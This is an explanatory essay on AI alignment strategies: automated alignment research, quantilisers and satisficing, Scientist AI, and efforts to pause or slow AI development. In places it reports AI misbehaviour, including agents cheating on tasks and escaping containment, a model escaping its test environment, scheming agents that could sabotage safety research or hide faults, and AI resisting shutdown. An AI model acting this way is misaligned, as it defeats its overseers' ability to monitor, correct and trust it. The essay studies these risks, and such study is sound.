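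### AI systems that do alignment research

Ellul thought that people always answer the problems of technique with more technique, and a leading plan for aligning very powerful AI fits his description perfectly. The plan is to have AI systems do the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, describe a typical version:

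1. Researchers build AI agents that can run experiments, and confirm that the agents aren't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of their own.
2. The agents help to align a slightly more capable generation and collect evidence that it is safe.
3. If the evidence is good enough, the new generation joins the work and does the same for its successor.
4. People hand over more of the research each time, until the agents are better than they are at all of it.

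Anthropic argues that safety research will need this kind of help to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Ellul might have replied that AI companies are creating much of that need by automating the rest of their research. That is a reason to ask them to slow down, but if they won't, leaving safety research to people alone would make it fall further behind.

Early results are impressive but fairly narrow. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The copies did better than human researchers, but the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production, as The Decoder reported.

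*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment that followed in August. Claude agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on ten faults, including deception and flattery. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. For deception the average was 85%, equivalent to raising a score from 60 to 94 out of 100. The average for proposals by human safety researchers was 20%, but they had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

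Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8, which had missed most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for a plan in which each generation of models aligns a stronger one. But the agents mostly refined published methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same known technique. Sarewitz and Nelson would have expected this, since the agents had clear scores to improve and an existing technical core to work on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

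### Where the plan needs trust

The plan relies on trust from the first step, because a scheming agent could sabotage the research meant to expose it. In the August experiment, a monitor that was itself a Claude model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model being monitored still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

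Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent schemes. Nobody can safely test whether a very powerful model would seize control if it had the chance, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves. People are often bad at such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether. Experiments eventually exposed that mistake, but researchers might discover a mistake about a dangerous AI only after its release.

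Training could also make the agents' mistakes harder to find. If reviewers reward research that convinces them, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss, much as pesticide leaves the resistant insects. The agents might also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name from which a model could infer that it is being tested for scheming.

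Many sound studies can together mislead if they all depend on the same assumption. Suppose researchers give a new model a 10% chance of scheming, then run ten studies, each of which would clear a scheming model half the time and an honest one every time. If all ten find the model safe and the studies are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.01%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten share a false assumption and would have cleared any model, the chance of scheming is about 2%, or 200 times as high, even if nobody made a mistake within any single study. With a 2% risk in each of ten generations, the chance that at least one is scheming would be about 18%, and that generation would then be doing the research on its successors.

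### Is checking easier than producing?

The best reply to these worries is that people can often check work they couldn't have done. A cluster of computers may take weeks to find the two prime factors of a 200-digit number, but anyone with a laptop can multiply them to check the answer. If alignment research is like this, whoever produces it doesn't have to be trustworthy. The August experiment partly worked this way, because the agents' methods also had to succeed on tests the agents had never seen, and a persuasive explanation couldn't have raised their scores on those tests.

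How well the reply works depends on what an agent claims. A researcher can check the claim that a certain prompt makes a model lie by entering the prompt, but she can't confirm that no prompt will ever make it lie, even by trying a few million. So a laboratory can use AI agents to look for faults without trusting them much, but it has to trust them far more to accept their word that a model has none.

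An agent might also not report the faults it finds. A laboratory can test for this by planting faults and counting how many the agent reports, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar exercises, including one in which an AI hides errors in a collection of research papers and a team of people tries to find them with AI help.

Another proposal is to have two AI systems debate a piece of research, so that a human judge only has to decide the step on which they disagree. This could work well for a mathematical proof, where one false step invalidates the argument. It is less suited to a safety assessment based on dozens of uncertain studies, because the mistake may lie in how the studies overlap rather than in any one of them. Bowkis and colleagues think existing debate methods can't yet deal with this.

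Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes when rushed, so the agents don't have to be perfect to be an improvement. But a laboratory can at least avoid relying mostly on closely related models for evidence that a model is safe. It could use a rival company's model to check the work, since systems with different training are less likely to miss the same errors, though both will have been trained on much of the same internet text.

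## Would AI that aims at enough be safer?

Nobody can yet check a powerful model's aims with confidence, so it would help if slightly wrong aims did little damage. O'Neill and colleagues think AI would be safer if it aimed at enough of something instead of as much as possible. This is the ecological tradition's most concrete advice on AI design, and alignment researchers have studied versions of it for more than ten years.

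### From selling a house to the Doughnut

The American economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 for the way people choose when they can't compare every option. A woman selling her house doesn't know what offers will come next month, so she sets a price that would be good enough, which Simon called an aspiration level, and accepts the first offer that reaches it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than a low-effort way of optimising, because reaching the target changes behaviour. Once the seller gets an offer at her price, she stops looking. If she sets the price too high, she may never stop, and the paper found the same in simulated choosers.

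O'Neill and colleagues use the word in a more demanding sense. They want AI to meet several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. Exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another, just as plenty of food doesn't make up for a lack of clean water. They take their thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth whose inner ring marks the least that people need and whose outer ring marks the most pressure the planet can safely bear. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, had already warned AI researchers that a single scale of value causes problems when a system has several objectives that can't be reduced to one another.

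### How a good measure goes bad

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if doing so causes a crash. Suppose human traders might come up with any of 1,000 plans, all equally likely. Of these, 999 are harmless, with returns spread evenly between a 10% loss and a 10% gain. The remaining plan earns 60% by setting off a crash that costs everyone else $1 billion.

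The return is a good measure of success among the harmless plans, but a more thorough search is more likely to select the plan that causes the crash. A program that compares ten randomly chosen plans has a 1% chance of finding that plan, while a program that compares all 1,000 will always choose it.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms, which tend to appear in turn as optimisation gets stronger. Weak optimisation favours options that scored well partly by luck. Stronger optimisation may change the measure without changing what it stands for, as when someone heats a thermometer to warm a room. The third form appears in extreme situations, such as the crash, where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In the fourth, other agents manipulate the measure on purpose.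 *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that training never satisfies an objective perfectly, so developers couldn't be sure of giving a model the right goal even if they had specified it perfectly.

### Why a satisficer can still be dangerous

Suppose the developer asks only for a return of at least 5%. About 250 harmless plans achieve this, but so does the crash. A satisficer treats all these plans as equally good, so the outcome depends on which one it finds first. In 2011 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a satisficer might also turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser would easily reach the target.

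A modest goal can lead to extreme behaviour if an AI tries to make certain of reaching it. An AI that aims to have $1 million in the bank can always make this slightly more likely by opening more accounts, guarding them against thieves and preventing anyone from switching it off.

O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a disaster from an AI tasked with getting humanity into the Doughnut than from one tasked with maximising GDP. But many of the Doughnut's social measures are percentages, such as the share of people without enough food, and a much smaller population would put less pressure on the planet. A powerful AI could therefore meet many of the thresholds by getting rid of people. Its designers could add a threshold to rule this out, but then they would have to foresee every disaster, as they would with a maximiser.

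*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes a method for keeping several measures within set ranges on average. Many different actions can usually achieve this, so designers can add safety rules for choosing among them. However, a system can meet its targets on average and still produce extreme results. For example, a heating system that keeps a room at 0°C half the time and 40°C the other half averages 20°C.

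Which quantity gets the threshold also matters. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) cites Simon in support of a method that keeps a model's safety score above a set level without trying to maximise it, because maximising safety could make the model too cautious to reason well. This is sensible engineering, but it settles for enough safety, whereas O'Neill and colleagues want developers to settle for enough output.

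### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called the quantiliser in the paper the institute was announcing. It ranks the actions people might ordinarily take, then picks one at random from the best fraction, *q*, such as the top 10%.

The appeal of this design is that it limits harms that nobody thought of. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that ordinary behaviour produces action *a*. The quantiliser takes *a* with probability *p*(*a*)/*q* if *a* is in the best fraction, and never takes it otherwise. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *c*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and is never below zero, then

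expected harm ≤ Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

At a *q* of 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, even if the designers know nothing about *c*. The table shows what happens with the 1,000 trading plans.

| *q* | Chance of a crash | Expected damage to others | Average return if there is no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100% (ordinary behaviour)** | 0.1% | $1 million | 0% |
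| **10%** | 1% | $10 million | 9.0% |
| **1%** | 10% | $100 million | 9.9% |
| **0.1% (maximiser)** | 100% | $1 billion | – |

Going from ordinary behaviour to the best tenth raises the return by nine percentage points, but going on to the best hundredth adds less than one more point and makes a crash ten times as likely.

The guarantee depends on ordinary behaviour being safe, and *Embedded Agency* asks where designers would get a set of actions they could trust. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each time, a quantiliser with a *q* of 1% has a chance of up to one in 10,000. Over 10,000 actions, the risk is about 1% for ordinary behaviour and up to 63% for the quantiliser. The quantiliser also has to choose among whole plans, because picking from the best tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular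 sequence of steps ten billion times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour.

The same limit applies to brilliant plans. If one human plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantiliser with a *q* of 10% finds it at most once in 100,000 attempts. This is why Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says weaker optimisation is unlikely to be worth the lost performance. The paper also discusses training that optimises only a short way ahead. When a model writes the tests for a program and then the program itself, rewarding the final result can teach it to write easy tests. In one experiment, researchers avoided this by rewarding each step according to an overseer's opinion of it.

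*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that, for most possible goals, many kinds of decision-maker, including quantilisers, will tend to stay on, because an AI that is still running can reach many more outcomes than one that is switched off. But Taylor's bound still holds. If people in the AI's position would resist being switched off only one time in a million, a quantiliser with a *q* of 1% would do so at most one time in 10,000.

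A comment on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantiliser an open problem, which is true for long plans. For single answers, developers already do something similar when they sample *n* answers from a model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. This can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely as before. The penalty in RLHF for straying from the original model also restrains optimisation, but it sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become, so a large enough reward can make a rare answer almost certain.

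### Can language models keep two needs in balance?

Language models might seem unlikely to behave like maximisers, because they learn from people, who usually stop eating when they have had enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this in simple simulations of 100 steps, running each ten times. In one, a model had to keep the level of a bodily need near a target of 100 by choosing how much to consume, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both mostly managed this.

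When they had two needs to meet, both models often did well for a while and then let one go far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more for its second need and finished almost 11,000 units above the target, while keeping the first need near its target. In another simulation, the models had to divide ten units a step between two goods, each of which brought smaller rewards the more they had of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku started sensibly in one trial but took only the first good for the last 90 steps. A hint about balance helped but didn't prevent every failure.

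Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers train models to add up rewards too simply. If the reward is a plain sum, ten units of one good and none of another count as much as five of each. If the reward is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, five of each score about 4.5 and ten of one score about 3.2. A maximiser would then choose five of each, so a developer can get some of what O'Neill and colleagues want without giving up maximising.

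These results are only a warning, because the published examples illustrate the failures without showing how common they were. Both models were small and are now old. The instructions also told them to "optimise for the best rewards", which is a poor way to ask for moderation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose acknowledge that the models may simply have been copying their own recent actions.

AI agents also make the opposite mistake of stopping before they have enough. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of valid items and found that they often stopped early or submitted duplicates. Software that tracked verified progress raised the success rate to between 69% and 78% on one kind of task, and to between 25% and 50% on another where standard software had completed nothing. An AI that aims at enough needs a reliable check on whether it has reached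 that point, and keeping the count outside the model may be safer.

### Convivial tools

Illich thought about limits from the user's side. A convivial tool, such as the telephone, leaves its users in control, since they can say what they like to whomever they choose. An industrial tool makes people depend on it, and may gain what he called a radical monopoly by removing the alternatives. Cars do this when a city spreads out so far that people can no longer walk to work.

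In 2018 the German researcher Andrea Vetter turned this idea into a matrix for assessing technologies, and O'Neill and colleagues recommend it. Its users consider how a technology affects relations between people, who can get and use it, how easily people can adapt it, what it does to living things, and whether it suits its purpose. They consider each question for the technology's materials, manufacture, use and infrastructure, which gives 20 cells. The matrix is meant to help a group discuss a technology, so it has no single score to maximise.

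A small translation model on a user's own laptop does well on use, because she can run it offline and adapt it to her dialect, but badly on manufacture, because only a few giant factories can make the chips. An AI agent on a company's servers is easy to use, but the company can change it overnight. Deron (2025), in *Sprouting technology otherwise, hospicing negative commons*, mentions a solar-powered website built on the idea that being online most of the time is enough.

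Safety conflicts with conviviality when a model is dangerous, because anyone who can adapt the model can also remove its safety training. The matrix works very well for cargo bikes, but it gives little guidance on how much harm a stranger could do with the technology.

### A scientist without goals

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer tools to agents that make decisions for people. Alignment researchers had debated this long before. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows a driver the best route but doesn't drive the car.

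The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its actions would be limited to estimating probabilities. It would develop theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions. If a company states that its product is safe, the system would record that the company said so and separately estimate whether it is true. A model that learns to imitate people doesn't separate the two, and may pick up people's lies and their wish to survive.

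Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. Suppose a model predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because frightened customers withdraw their money. If the developer rewarded forecasts that came true after release, training would favour forecasts that cause what they predict. A Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data, so its training would not reward it for causing a bank run.

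Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

They sort possible predictors into bands by how well they do in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that *R* is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that *C* is small because training never rewards this. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

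Like Taylor's, this argument starts from a set in which dangerous cases are rare and limits how much selection can favour them. The two arguments also share a weakness, because neither proof supplies the numbers it needs. Nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. The 2026 paper gives requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable data but no finished method, and it leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, and agents that other people build around the predictor.

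### Why tools become agents

The last of these is the usual objection to tool AI. A user can ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program can automate these steps. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI acknowledges the problem and says that technical measures alone can't solve it.

In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that users would want to turn tool AIs into agents because agents are more useful. A person has to read a tool's advice before acting on it, which makes the tool's user slower than a rival with an agent. He also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to read, which experiments to run and when to think for longer.

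The market in 2026 largely supports him. All the leading companies sell agents, and experienced users of Anthropic's coding tool give it more freedom than new users do. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible". According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio's non-profit LawZero started in 2025 with $40 million, about as much as Anthropic's revenue every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. Agents kept selling even in a year when some of them escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, as Bengio recounts in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*.

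But tools do well where people mainly want an answer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists around the world without running their laboratories. A Scientist AI could also be useful alongside agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it could act as a guardrail for any agent, however its developer built it, by estimating the risk of harm from each proposed action and blocking those above a set limit. Companies could adopt this without giving up their best-selling products.

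The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent, which could be expensive. It would also have to limit the total risk from all the agent's actions, as well as the risk from each one. If it allowed any action with less than a one-in-10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that took a million actions could still cause nearly 100 serious accidents.

### What the advice adds

The advice to satisfice adds little to the engineering. Alignment researchers already had a more exact version, the quantiliser, and had found the main flaw in the simple one. O'Neill and colleagues don't explain how a machine should choose among the many plans that would meet its thresholds, which is the hard part. Their preference for tools over agents also has a long history in AI safety.

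DeepMind objects that weaker optimisation gives up performance, but how much that matters depends on how much performance people need and who bears the risk. Suppose the trader in the table manages $1 billion. Moving from the best tenth of plans to the best hundredth earns about $9 million more if there is no crash, and adds $90 million to the expected damage to other people. The trader will choose the best hundredth if others bear the losses, and the best tenth if the law makes the trader pay for them. A researcher can prove what each value of *q* guarantees, but the choice of *q* also depends on laws and on what the public counts as enough. Post-growth economists have thought about that for much longer than alignment researchers have.

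## Can a society decide not to build a technology?

The public may also decide not to have a technology at all. All three critical traditions allow for this. Heidegger wanted people to be able to let go of a device, Ellul proposed an ethics in which people choose not to do everything they are capable of, and Illich and the degrowth movement wanted people to set limits through politics. Ellul doubted that a technological society would ever choose such restraint, but societies have done so more often than he expected.

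### Why early writers on existential risk set the option aside

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should "relinquish" the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The philosophers who began to study existential risk soon afterwards mostly disagreed. Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability technology can provide unless technological development stops altogether. If he is right, banning one technology only delays it.

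Bostrom therefore recommended differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. For example, a government might fund a vaccine against a family of viruses before anyone learns to make those viruses deadlier. Alignment research follows the same strategy, since someone who thinks superintelligent AI is coming anyway will want the aligned kind to come first.

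Bostrom's definition of existential risk gave him another reason to reject relinquishment. It covered any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. By this definition, a society that permanently gave up advanced technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, even if everyone in it lived well.

The conjecture is a weaker argument against bans than it looks, because it has no time limit. It would still hold if a ban delayed a dangerous technology by 200 years, and a delay that long would be very useful.

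### Cremer and Kemp's objections

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised this way of thinking from inside the field. Cremer worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They point out that most of the estimated risk of extinction comes from new technologies, yet the field's main texts rarely discuss how to stop the dangerous ones. They see no reason why speeding up and slowing down many technologies in the right order worldwide should be easier than banning a few. They also doubt that anyone can tell decades ahead which inventions will be dangerous. They note that researchers who consider it hopeless to stop AI are often willing to stop risky experiments in biology. One explanation they suggest is that these researchers want advanced AI, which is central to their hopes for the future.

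The half of Bostrom's plan that slows dangerous technologies down needs much the same laws and agreements as a ban. A defender of Bostrom can rightly reply that speeding up other technologies does not, because one rich donor can pay for a vaccine, while a ban works only if nearly everyone obeys it.

Enforcement is a harder problem for Cremer and Kemp. Bostrom suggested that if a future invention let almost anyone destroy a city, civilisation might survive only by watching everybody all the time. Cremer and Kemp fear that such proposals could help create a dictatorship, since governments have often used emergencies to extend their powers. But a ban on something a few people could build in a garage would need much of the same surveillance. Bans are easier to defend when the technology needs a factory, or a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

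Their paper drew particular criticism for saying it is unclear why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should abhor a long future without industry. Before industrialisation, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, and people of any philosophy can abhor that. But their case for stopping particular technologies doesn't depend on this remark, and they would keep the means to deal with asteroids and volcanoes.

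Their main historical example is also rather weak. The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned hostile changes to the environment, and research into them seems to have dwindled. But cloud seeding had never worked very well, so countries gave up little by signing.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge which risks are worth taking. They cite evidence that the public is often more cautious than its government, as with nuclear weapons. Caution can also be misdirected. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while still burning coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power.

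### Technologies that people have slowed down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, noticed the same silence among people who worried about AI. She knew people who thought they might design a superintelligent AI of perfect goodness, but thought it deluded to try to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. She also notes that Alexander Fleming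 noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Her list is a quick survey, and some entries are better evidence than others. People neglected penicillin rather than deciding against it, and nobody is neglecting AI. She also lists fracking, which France banned in 2011 while the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer. The strep vaccine is a real case of restraint, but that restraint may have led to many deaths. The list does refute the idea that every profitable technology arrives as fast as engineers can build it.

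Grace also thinks coordination can be less elaborate than people imagine. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because nobody wants to eat it. If every developer believed that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, they would hardly need a treaty. But developers disagree about the danger, and one who puts the risk at 5% may decide to go ahead.

### Four attempts at restraint

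In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, all researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

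The American government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976. The next year, a team in San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used material the government hadn't yet approved. Officials relaxed the rules as research continued without a disaster. The full pause had lasted only about seven months while scientists worked out rules, which makes Asilomar a poor precedent for giving up a technology altogether.

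The organisers at Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, although Soviet biologists attended and their government was starting to apply the new methods to weapons. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The 1972 treaty extended the ban to other countries but set up no inspections. The Soviet programme that expanded under the treaty employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. The norm against using these weapons has nonetheless held fairly well, and no country has openly used them in war since 1945.

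Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. An international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to use it until researchers had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed to its use. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans but hadn't alerted the authorities. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, and that none explicitly allowed it. The restraint has mostly held, even without a treaty, but some people still want to end it. In 2025 an American start-up raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing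 can be made safe.

Supersonic airliners failed for more ordinary reasons. In 1964 the American government flew jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test public tolerance of sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents said they could never get used to them. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, after a campaign about noise, cost and pollution. Two years later American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but only 14 flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003. The American ban lasted more than fifty years before President Trump ordered regulators to lift it in 2025.

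### What the successes had in common

The people who held back in these cases usually gave up little they badly needed. Nixon still had nuclear weapons, airlines still had ordinary jets, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease could have their embryos screened instead. Berg and his colleagues paused their experiments but expected to resume them.

Violations were also hard to hide where restraint worked best. Everyone under a supersonic airliner can hear it, and He Jiankui wanted the world to know about the gene-edited twins. But a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, which is one reason the Soviet programme survived for so long. Restraint was easier, too, when a few organisations could refuse to provide something essential, such as research grants or a licence to fly.

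AI shares some of these features. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company manufactures most of the chips used for AI. A few companies train the most capable models, in data centres that are visible from space. So if enough governments agreed, they could find and stop the largest training runs.

Giving up the gains from AI would be much harder. Nixon renounced biological weapons that his generals hardly wanted, while AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a quarter and armies are eager for their products. There is also no clear line between safe and dangerous models, whereas there is one between editing an embryo for research and implanting it.

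A ban on large training runs would weaken over time, too. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that improved methods halve the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 550 in five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict the research that makes training more efficient. The research would be harder to police than the chips, because much of it consists of ideas and small experiments.

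### From the pause letter to Anthropic's delay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed, founded an AI company the same year. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement.

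People who live near proposed data centres have stopped more construction than either letter has. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise, so a developer can often satisfy them or build elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre. The developer continued the project outside the city limits with a design that needed less water.

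By 2026 some AI companies were asking for help to slow down. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the company really wanted to slow down. The 1987 missile treaty is a demanding model, since it let American and Soviet inspectors visit the other country's bases and watch its missiles being destroyed.

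The next month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing AI research done by AI systems, but they didn't ask for a pause.

In August, OpenAI paused its training of frontier models after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed such moves but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions by single companies.

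In September, Amodei (2026) came to support a general slowdown, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, although no accident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to work such as alignment. Moving them partly answers Giansiracusa, because they are expensive and Anthropic could have used them to build its next product.

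### How six weeks became three days

Amodei and his critics measure the delay differently. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, measures it by what Anthropic gives up in the race, and calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, measures it by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, and gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days.

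The second figure is so much smaller because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with help from the models they already have. If, for example, the new model would make this research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late would set the research back by about 6% of 42 days, or two and a half days. Stopping all research for six weeks would set it back the full 42 days. Lifland thinks his group's estimate is slightly too low, but the true delay would have to be about fifteen times that estimate to reach six weeks.

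So a company that slows down alone can lose much of its lead while the world gains very little time. If a rival develops the dangerous capabilities first, the world may gain none.

A shorter delay can have a larger effect if the company repeats it. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei suggests the law should require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's own model, so its figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. The table shows how much different waiting periods would delay three milestones.

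| Wait before using each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| **60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland)** | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays accumulate because each generation of models helps to build the next, but they don't add up to years because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

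Whether a few months would be enough depends on how soon researchers could solve alignment. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping AI altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks safety will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

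Stopping all AI developers would take an agreement and a way to check that they were keeping to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor them better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies could cheat. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly enough to pass. They prefer limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could check at the data centre.

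### The case for a lasting plateau

Some philosophers have considered stopping AI for far longer than a few months. Cappelen and Hawthorne, who made the argument about the climber, have also worked with Simon Goldstein on how humanity might survive AI. One way is a "cultural plateau", in which people ban the research that would make AI dangerously powerful. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Skjelbred, takes up this idea and includes temporary bans.

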